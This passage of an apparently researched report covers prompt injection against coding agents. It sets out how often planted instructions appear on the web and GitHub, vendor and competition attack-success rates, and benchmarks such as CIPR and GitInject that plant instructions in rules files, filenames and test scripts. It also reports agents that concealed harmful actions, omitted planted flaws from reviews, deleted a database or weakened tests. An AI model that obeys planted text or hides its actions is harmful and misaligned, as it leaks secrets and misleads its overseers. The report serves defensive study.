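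Nakibly and Babo compare this with their own result and conclude that GitHub's 16 per million is close to the web's 13. They calculate the web figure by dividing all 15,387 cases by the 1.2 billion addresses, although 3,312 of those cases came from the two search engines. Counting only the 12,075 from Common Crawl gives about ten per million. The two rates also measure slightly different things, since one study looked for hidden text and the other for particular phrases, whether hidden or not. The web cases came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), because one site can repeat the same instruction on thousands of pages.

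Injections on the web and on GitHub differ more in purpose than in rate. On the web, the largest group, 8,894, were meant to disrupt any AI that read the page, typically by making it produce nonsense. There were 4,093 meant to protect personal information or copyright and 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors, and some injections had more than one purpose. Most were aimed at crawlers that collect data, and Khodayari and colleagues did not identify coding agents as a type of target. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system prompt, whereas theft was the attackers' most common goal on GitHub. Website owners wrote about 81% of the Common Crawl cases, and under 2% came from users' comments and posts.

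Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections. Given a page as plain text, the models followed the planted instruction 3.9% of the time, and the small models did so 8% of the time. With the page's HTML, the overall rate fell to 1.1%, probably because the code shows that a passage is hidden. Part of the drop occurred because longer inputs caused more models to fail before they produced a usable answer. Still, a tool that reduces a fetched page to plain text may remove clues that help a model recognise an injection. The models were only writing summaries, so these rates don't show how often an agent with tools would act on such a page.

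Google did a similar search of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It looked for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match and had people check the results. As on GitHub, most of the initial matches were articles and papers about prompt injection. The genuine cases included pranks, attempts to get a business recommended and requests that AI systems stay away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete the reader's files, but these were crude, and Google thought many were experiments by individual website owners.

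Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and it expects them to become more numerous and more sophisticated. It published no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents, but a percentage without totals is not enough to support that claim. Web archives would miss a site that showed its planted text only to agents and sent the archive's crawler an ordinary page.

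## How often do current agents obey such instructions?

In published tests, the most resistant models obey a planted instruction in well under 1% of single attempts. Other recent models obey much more often, and the rates usually rise when the attacker can try repeatedly.

These figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, as each study defines it. They depend on who wrote the attacks, how many tries the attackers had and what protections surrounded the model, so percentages from different tests are rarely comparable.

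### What developers report about their own models

AI developers publish safety test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

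Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes July results for Opus 5 on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published the comparison, and a company has more reason to publish results that favor its own model.

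Anthropic also tests coding separately, with attackers who revise their text after seeing how the model responds. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack, even with 200 attempts and no added safeguards. According to Digital Applied (2026), the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave a success rate of 0.41% for such attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario, and 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

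The newer Opus 4.8 did not match Opus 4.6's perfect score, though Anthropic may have made the attacks harder in the meantime. But the blogger cozypet points out that, by Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8 without safeguards was also less robust than Opus 4.7. Upgrading to a newer model therefore does not necessarily improve resistance to injection.

*Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly in tasks where the agent operates a graphical interface.

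Extra safeguards lower the rates by very different amounts. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as claiming that the rate for Opus 5 drops to about zero when the model is combined with Auto Mode, a setting in Claude Code, and probes that detect injections. His claim concerns the whole product, so it does not apply to a team that runs the same model in its own harness.

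The most detailed rates are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in an update of 3 August, indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on Sol, the largest model, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, the smallest. These are averages over OpenAI's own test environments. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has since published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, for a newer generation.

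An average can hide large differences between the routes by which text reaches an agent. The security company NeuralTrust notes that in OpenAI's June card, Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for resisting injections through connectors (ready-made links to outside services) but 0.910 for those through function calls, which coding agents use for much of their work.

The ranking of models also changes with the attacks. Of the three models, Luna had the lowest rate in OpenAI's tests, but Sol was the most robust in Anthropic's account of the Gray Swan benchmark. When Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 real attacks from GitHub, Luna was the only one of five models that obeyed any of them. A team that picks a model by its average score may therefore pick the wrong one for its own workflow.

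### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan also runs a public competition in which anyone can try to redirect an agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first edition, which tested 13 models from the second half of 2025 or earlier. UK and US government institutes and several AI developers took part in the work. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

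Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through a realistic conversation between a user and an agent. The participant controlled one passage in the material the agent was about to read. In the 15 coding scenarios, this could be a comment, a configuration file or the description of a pull request. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls.

To succeed in most scenarios, the participant had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and give the user a final answer that concealed it. Ordinary software checked the agent's actions, and a language model judged the answer. Dziemian and colleagues added the concealment requirement because users tend to read only the final answer.

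| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 8.5% |

Attacks succeeded at least once against even Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models were not clearly more robust. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's training affects its robustness more than its general ability does.

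Across all models, attacks succeeded in 2.51% of attempts on coding agents, 3.13% on agents operating a graphical interface and 4.82% on agents using other tools. The researchers suggest that the rate for coding agents may be lower because the coding scenarios, which they based on transcripts of real coding sessions, looked more like the models' safety training. Participants chose which scenarios to attack, which makes the comparison less reliable.

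The headline rates understate how often agents did harm, because the competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent also concealed the harmful action. If an agent sent a stranger the project's credentials and then admitted it, the attack would count as a failure even though the stranger had the credentials. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 carried it out in 1–3% of attempts.

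Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually lack these advantages, which is a good reason not to treat the rates as a forecast of real attacks. But "upper bound" is too strong. The rates average over all attempts, including those by beginners and early drafts that participants later improved, so a skilled attacker could do better.

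### Why a low rate per attempt does not settle the matter

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic has described a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

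Several published results include both a single-attempt rate and a rate for repeated attempts, so the formula can be checked against them. The coding figures for Opus 4.5 come from CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, and its figures on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

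| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan (2026) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan (2026) | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.7% | 17.5% within 200 | 75% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
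| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |

The rates climb with repeated attempts, but less than the formula predicts, and the gap is largest when there are many attempts. This is probably because scenarios differ in how often the agent obeys. If the agent obeys half the time in one of 50 scenarios and never in the other 49, the average success rate for a single attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the weak one and still failed in the rest, so the rate is 2%, while the formula predicts 63%.

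If a team's workflow resembles the weak scenario, its agent obeys half of the injection attempts, despite the 1% average. A team can learn more by testing its own agent on the inputs it actually reads than from a published average.

Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. A person who sees why one version failed can write a better one, so the chance of success rises with each attempt. In the competition, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. For several models it grew faster for a while, perhaps because someone found a method that worked and reused it.

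A model's response to the same text can vary too. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, but many reruns failed. One refusal in a developer's test is therefore weak evidence that the agent will refuse the same planted instruction on the next run.

The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the input. A stranger who filed 100 malicious issues on one project would probably attract attention. But if the project's workflow is public, the stranger can test the attack on a copy first.

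One text can also reach many agents. If 1,000 agents read the same release notes and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying an instruction in them, two will obey on average. This average holds whether or not the agents behave independently. But if they all run the same model in similar harnesses, they may tend to fail together, so that most of the time none obey but occasionally a large number do.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

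A fixed test runs the same prewritten attacks on every system. An adaptive attacker targets one system, watches how it responds and revises the attack until it succeeds or the attempts run out. Real attackers can do this too, so a low attack success rate on a fixed test can make a defence look stronger than it is.

Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and ran them on all the models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tested Opus 4.5 with only those attacks would have measured a success rate of 0%, although participants who targeted it directly had succeeded in 13 scenarios. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models.

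The researchers also ran the selected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had probably improved the model, but the comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro, because participants had tailored some of the attacks to Gemini 2.5 Pro and none to its successor.

Fixed tests also become less useful over time, because developers can train new models to refuse attacks that have been published or shared with them. Those models may still be vulnerable to slightly different attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. They therefore planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models. Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)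 by the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, which should be closer to what developers use.

OpenAI has automated the adaptive attacker by training a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. The company explains in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models scored so high on the usual robustness tests that the tests no longer revealed much. It rewarded GPT-Red for each successful injection and the defending models for resisting while still finishing their tasks, so each side had to improve as the other did. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, says in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), "It's extremely persistent about drilling down into an attack that it has discovered."

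OpenAI set GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a rebuilt version of the competition. It found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Human testers found one in 13%, as Channel 24's *Искусственный хакер от OpenAI* reports. These percentages are shares of scenarios, so they cannot be compared with the competition's rates per attempt. They suggest that a model can seem fairly safe when people test it and still have weaknesses that a more patient attacker would find in most scenarios.

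OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack, which imitates the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning, fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but fools Sol less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.1's weakness fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge where text came from largely by its style.

Sol also fails on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence about other attackers, since Sol learned from GPT-Red. The 3.77% from OpenAI's indirect tests is more relevant to a coding agent that reads strangers' issues, because injections in those issues are indirect.

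Fixed tests are still useful because they are easy to repeat, so a team can run one after every change of model or harness to check for regressions. An agent that falls for old, published attacks is clearly unsafe, though one that resists them may be unsafe too.

### Running planted scripts

A coding agent can also carry out an attack without following any planted instruction. When a developer asks it to run a project's tests, it runs whatever code the test files contain. If an attacker has put malicious code in those files, the agent will run it by doing what the developer asked.

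Zhu and colleagues measured this failure in August 2026 with a benchmark called CIPR. They took 20 real repositories in four programming languages and altered a build or test file in each so that it would send a secret to an outside server. In half of the cases the malicious code was in the file itself, and in the other half the file called a script stored deeper in the project. An attack counted as successful if the secret reached the researchers' mock server.

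The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4. The agent could use all its tools without asking for approval. The researchers varied the task, the wording of the request and the rules files or similar add-on instructions.

| What the developer asked for | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% |
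| Add a feature | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% |

These rates are far higher than the developers' figures for prompt injection, but the two are consistent, because a model that ignored every instruction in a README or an issue could still run a poisoned test suite, as could a careful human programmer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rates are lower for features and bugs because these tasks involve more selective reading and editing. That makes the agent less likely to run the poisoned file, so the lower rates don't show better judgement.

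When the agent opened the poisoned file, its response depended on the task. In test runs, the attack succeeded 51% of the time and the agent warned the user 11% of the time. In setup runs, the figures were 26% and 36%. These rates come from a separate breakdown whose overall rates differ slightly from the main results. In one project, the agent spotted a suspicious installation step during setup and raised an alarm, but when asked to run the same project's tests, it treated the malicious file as part of the test equipment and carried on.

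The wording of the request had a smaller effect. With very short, vague requests, the odds of a successful attack were about 29% lower than with the standard wording. Zhu and colleagues give two incompatible explanations. In their results they suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore more and so discover the poisoned file, but in their case study the agent explored less and never reached it. The second explanation has some support, since the agent in the case study ran two test commands instead of six. Vague requests are not much of a defence, because the attack in that case failed when the agent did less of its job.

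The pattern held in smaller experiments with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in the open-source agent OpenCode, and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Running tests was always the most dangerous task. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the four combinations, but it differed from the others in both model and harness, so the experiments can't show which of the two made it more resistant.

Zhu and colleagues also gave some agents explicit security rules, such as to ask before making a network request or not to run unverified code. Agents with these rules warned the user more often, but the attacks' success rate was not clearly lower. In many cases, the agent warned the user only after it had run the malicious code and leaked the secret.

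## Why should trust be decided before text enters the context?

When the harness fetches issue #123, it has reliable information about where the text came from. It made the request, so it has the address, the repository and the name of the account that posted the issue, and it can check on GitHub whether that account belongs to the project. The stranger can't change any of this by wording the issue differently.

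Once the harness has added the issue to the context, the model can judge where it came from only by reading, and any label is just more text beside the stranger's. Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs such labels. They also tested false statements about origin by placing one command in 212 templates, about a quarter of which contained a false claim that the text came from the user. When they ranked the templates by how user-like the command looked in the model's internal representations, the templates with that claim made up all of the top 5%.

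The argument for deciding trust early has three steps:

1. When a text arrives, the harness has information about its origin that the writer can't alter through wording.
2. Once the text is in the context, the model's estimate of its origin depends partly on what the writer chose to say.
3. A rule that depends on origin should therefore use the harness's information. An example is "a stranger's issue may not lead to changes in the list of administrators".

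The harness could record each text's origin outside the context and apply the rule only when the model proposes a tool call. But it has to make that record when the text arrives, and it can't tell which passage prompted the call, because the model computes each step from everything in the context. If the context contains a stranger's issue, the harness has to assume the issue may have influenced any later action. Before the text enters the context, the harness has simpler choices, such as leaving the text out or giving the agent fewer permissions for that task.

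The harness records which account posted a text, but that account may have copied some of it from elsewhere. This record is still better evidence of the text's source than its wording is.

### Why each input needs its own rule

OWASP's advice to treat all repository content as untrusted is a sensible default, but it doesn't settle what each input may influence.

These inputs have legitimate uses that differ too much for one rule to cover. An issue about two-digit years should lead the agent to the date-handling code, not to changes in who can sign in. A log can show that a package is missing, but the decision to install it should depend on the project's own list of dependencies. The agent can learn from release notes that an option has a new name, but the notes are a poor reason to skip a security check on that release, since the people who wrote them also wrote the code. A maintainer's review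 comment may redirect a whole change, while the same comment from someone with no role in the project is only a suggestion.

Some inputs, such as filenames, are easy to forget. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the code editor Windsurf, which added filenames to the model's prompt. An attacker could put instructions in a filename, so a rule that covered only file contents would have missed the attack.

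The rule also depends on what the agent reading the text can access. A README from an unknown project can do little harm to an agent in an isolated environment with no credentials, but it deserves much more caution if the agent has a token that can publish releases.

Even a single file can need two trust rules. The AGENTS.md on a project's main branch contains instructions that the maintainers have accepted, while the AGENTS.md in a stranger's pull request is only a proposal. Their contents may be nearly the same, so only their provenance distinguishes them.

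### How text gains standing as agents pass it on

A harness can start with the right information about origin and lose it later. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, studied this in six coding harnesses. They sorted the text in a context into three levels of authority:

tool < user < system-effective

Tool output has the least authority, the user's requests have more, and the top level covers system prompts and anything else the harness places above the user's messages. If P(c) is the level at which a text c first enters, and Pₖ(c) is its level after the harness has carried it into later contexts k times, the text has gained false standing when

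Pₖ(c) > P(c)

In one test, a repository contained a server with an obvious backdoor and a request for the agent to start it. Codex with GPT-5.5 read the request, inspected the server and refused. In another version, the text led Codex to delegate the task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. The harness presented the task to the subagent as a message from the user, and the subagent started the server.

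He et al. tried 13 harmful goals on each harness, with up to ten attempts at each goal. Through delegation, they achieved all 13 goals on all six harnesses. The success rate per attempt ranged from 31.7% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 to 100% for Codex with GPT-5.5. They also tried three older kinds of attack that left the text at the level of tool output. Without an automatic permission check, these succeeded in 16 of 234 combinations of harness, method and goal, and 14 of the 16 were in Gemini CLI.

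The change of label may not explain the whole difference. A subagent also starts without the surrounding file or anything the main agent discovered, so it has fewer signs that the request is suspicious. Defenders can address both causes by preventing a stranger's request from reaching a new context as if the user had made it.

This can also happen without delegation. Some harnesses let an agent store a long-term goal or schedule a task, then present the stored text as a user message, possibly long after the agent read the original. OWASP warns that the commit messages and pull request descriptions an agent writes can influence later agents. In Meged's attack on OpenAI's workflow, a file that one agent wrote became the next agent's rules.

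OWASP recommends cleaning tool responses before one agent passes them to another, and not letting subagents inherit all of the parent agent's permissions. The notation of He and colleagues suggests a stricter rule, that no text may rise above the trust level at which it entered unless a person approves it. Summaries make this rule hard to apply. If an agent summarizes an issue written by a stranger, the words are the agent's, but they may still carry the stranger's request. A cautious harness would give the summary the lowest trust level of anything the agent had read. Since agents read files in almost every task, nearly everything they wrote would end up at that level.

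### Rules files have authority by design

The harness loads a rules file so that the agent will obey it. How much authority the file gets depends on the product. He et al. examined how harnesses build their requests and found that Codex places AGENTS.md at the level of a user message, while Kimi's coding agent and OpenCode place it above the user's messages. If an agent instead opens the same file with a file-reading tool, the contents arrive as tool output.

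In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker could do with a rules file. They used their test suite, AIShellJack, to put 314 harmful instructions into rules files from a public collection, then asked an agent to refactor a project. The agents ran a command that matched the attacker's goal in 41–84% of tests, depending on the product, model and project.

Success rates depended on the harness. On the same project, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 69.1% of the time in the editor Cursor and 52.2% in GitHub Copilot. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 76.8% and 41.1%. The developer's wording made little difference in a smaller test on Cursor, where 17 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeded with each of five requests, including some that never mentioned the rules file.

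These rates are for 2025 models with automatic approval turned on, and the researchers ran each test once. They counted some partial matches as successes, though in a sample they checked by hand, about 90% of the attacks counted as successful had run to completion. AIShellJack didn't test the same instructions by another route, so its results can't show whether the agents obeyed because of the file's status.

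### GitInject: the same payload by two routes

Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *GitInject*. They tested CI agents that start automatically, without a maintainer's approval, when an outsider opens a pull request or writes on an issue. In September 2026, GitHub's code search found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. Those counts don't show how many of the files use a vulnerable configuration.

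For each run, GitInject creates a new GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, plants the attack and triggers the agent. It then checks the outcome and deletes the repository. Where possible, ordinary software does the check, for instance by looking for a leaked token in a comment. A language model judges whether a code review missed a planted flaw, and the researchers read every such verdict they reported.

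The researchers tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every scenario applied to every workflow. Of the 23 combinations they attempted, 15 succeeded with at least one model. At least one serious attack succeeded against each provider's agent.

| Attacker's aim | Combinations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Steal credentials | 5 of 10 |
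| Make the agent overlook a security flaw | 5 of 6 |
| Find out about private repositories | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the project's bill | 4 of 4 |

The most important attacks used a rules file. Before a review, the workflow copies the proposed version of the project onto the machine where the agent runs. If a stranger's pull request adds a CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, the harness loads the file as the project's own instructions for the reviewing agent, even though the maintainers haven't accepted the change.

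In one scenario, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret values. The pull request's rules file excluded that kind of problem from the review. Claude left the flaw out of its review but reported it when the rules file was absent.

Isbarov and colleagues put the same payloads in the pull request's description instead of the rules file, keeping the model and workflow fixed. The attack succeeded from the rules file in all fourteen comparisons, but from the description in only four. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model. Its description column also includes attacks through issue text and leaves out the billing attack.

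| Model | From a description or issue | From a rules file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

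The fourteen comparisons cover only the seven models that obeyed a rules file at least once. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, and with them included, the route made a difference in ten of eighteen comparisons.

This is good evidence that a harness's decision about text entering the context can determine whether an attack works. Loading a file as instructions means trusting it, and these harnesses chose which files to load by name, regardless of who wrote them.

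For the Gemini tests, Isbarov and colleagues changed the workflow's default trigger so that pull requests from strangers could reach the project's secrets, an option Google documents with a security warning. A project that kept the default would not have exposed the Gemini key that one of the attacks stole.

### How far the result extends

Each result rests on five runs. On GitHub, all five runs of a combination always agreed, which looks more conclusive than it is. By the method Isbarov and colleagues used (a 95% Wilson interval), no successes in n runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as

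z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

Zero successes in five runs is compatible with a success rate as high as 43.4%, so a model that resisted an attack in all five might still obey it more than a third of the time. Five successes in five runs is compatible with a rate as low as 56.6%. Because the two ranges don't overlap, the evidence that the routes differ is stronger than the evidence for either rate alone.

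The exact wording probably doesn't explain the difference either. The researchers had a model paraphrase two of the payloads ten times each and tested the paraphrases on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every paraphrase worked when placed in the rules file, and none worked when placed in the description.

Isbarov and colleagues also repeated two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, using workflows they wrote themselves. Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on each platform when placed in a rules file. When placed in the description, both failed every time on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, the token theft succeeded in all five runs and the attempt to hide a flaw succeeded in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the description from its standing instructions, but they didn't check. If they are right,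 giving both texts the same authority removes whatever protection the model had offered against attacks in descriptions.

Most earlier benchmarks simulate an agent's tools, so they leave out much of what a harness does when text enters the context. Isbarov and colleagues ran three of them on 69 attacks with known outcomes in live workflows, where 14 had succeeded and 55 had failed. AgentDojo wrongly predicted that ten of the 14 successful attacks would fail and that eight of the 55 failed attacks would succeed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, so they matched the live results in 80% of cases but missed all 14 successes. They missed these mainly because their simulated machines didn't contain the credentials that a real workflow leaves on disk.

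A live run can also show that strangers can't carry out an attack. In one trial, a failing test put instructions into a build log, and a workflow passed that log to Claude for repair. From the repository owner's account, the attack worked five times out of five, and Claude attached a release label to code that nobody had reviewed. From a stranger's copy of the project, the workflow never started, because GitHub didn't supply information that the workflow required. The trial still shows directly that an agent can follow instructions from a log.

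### What the countermeasures stopped

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and on five ordinary review tasks to see how much each defence interfered with normal reviewing.

| Measure | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
| Don't leave GitHub's token in the copied project | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Hiding flaws, theft of the Gemini key, running up the bill |
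| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Hiding flaws, running up the bill |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | The three attacks that use the description |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything, though the agent could no longer merge |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | Hiding a flaw through the description, running up the bill |
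| Those three plus the author rule | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |

Removing Markdown files stopped all six rules-file attacks because the attacker's instructions never reached the context, but it also hides legitimate documentation from the reviewer. Restricting the agent's tools stopped the thefts, but the agent could still leave flaws out of its review, since that requires no tools.

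The author rule got a perfect score partly because all nine attacks came from outsiders. It would not stop a malicious rules file that a maintainer had already merged, and it works by refusing automatic reviews to the people whose contributions most need checking. The estimates of each defense's downsides are also rough, because they come from only five ordinary tasks. Not leaving the token on disk had no measured downside in these tests, so a project has little reason to delay it.

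### Could training the model be enough?

Model makers can also train the model to rank instructions by source, which researchers call an instruction hierarchy. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the ideal as a model trained to follow tool output only where it doesn't conflict with higher-priority instructions. This training began in 2024 with three levels, tested on GPT-3.5. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to five levels and gives violations more weight when the conflicting levels are further apart.

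If training worked reliably, it would have an important advantage over a set of rules, because a trained model could handle an input that nobody had thought to write a rule for, such as the filenames in Windsurf. There is evidence of progress. Six of the nine models in GitInject refused every payload from a description or issue, apart from the billing attack. The older attacks that He and colleagues tried mostly failed, and developers report low attack success rates for their newest models.

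But the ranking works only if the labels are correct. Even a perfectly trained model would obey a stranger's rules file if the harness presented it as the project's own. RoguePilot exploited the same weakness through an issue.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks in the rules files, even though the harness had given those files high authority. This supports the view that newer models are safer, but it isn't clear evidence that they rank instructions by source, since such a ranking would have favored obeying the files. The models may have judged the requests harmful or noticed that the file was part of the pull request. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the tests, obeyed both rules-file attacks, so a team can't assume that a more capable model will resist. GitInject didn't test the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released.

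According to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), this kind of training requires access to the model's internals, so a team that rents a model has to accept whatever training its maker has done. Even a trained model has to read a text before it can refuse it, so only a check before the model runs can avoid the charge for reading. In the billing attack, a very long description cost the project $1.11 when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused.

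### Could people review the output instead?

A reviewer can see that a result, such as an extra administrator, is wrong without knowing where the instruction behind it came from. Reviewing output also protects against the agent's ordinary mistakes, which are much more common than attacks.

Reviewing an agent's output works best when the output is a proposed change and nothing happens until a person has read all of it and accepted it. OWASP recommends using tools that highlight every changed file and requiring named people to approve changes to sensitive files. It also warns that agents sometimes delete failing tests or weaken their checks, so a passing test suite is not independent evidence that the change is sound.

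Some attacks leave no visible sign in the agent's output. When Claude left the flaw in the security module out of its review, the review looked normal, and a maintainer could have noticed this only by reviewing the code again. For this reason, limiting the agent to giving advice stopped none of the four GitInject attacks that hide a flaw.

Other attacks finish before anyone reviews them. A token posted in a public comment is already exposed by the time the maintainer reads it. In one of He and colleagues' tests, a Claude Code subagent deleted an application's database, then warned that it had done so and asked whether this was intended. Replacing the human reviewer with another model doesn't restore the missing information about where a request came from. In the same study, when a stranger's request appeared to come from the user, automatic reviewers approved actions they had classed as risky.

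Review can happen earlier, because GitHub can require a maintainer to approve a workflow before it runs on an outsider's contribution. If the maintainer refuses, the agent never starts and every attack in GitInject fails, but approval leaves the agent as exposed as before. The maintainer decides whether to trust the text before the agent reads it, so this protection depends on the maintainer noticing the problem in the contribution.

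### What if the task is to follow the document?

The hardest objection is that a strict boundary would prevent an agent from following a README when that is its job. Isbarov and colleagues make the same point ("Removing the trust removes the feature") about rules files, which are useful only because the agent obeys them.

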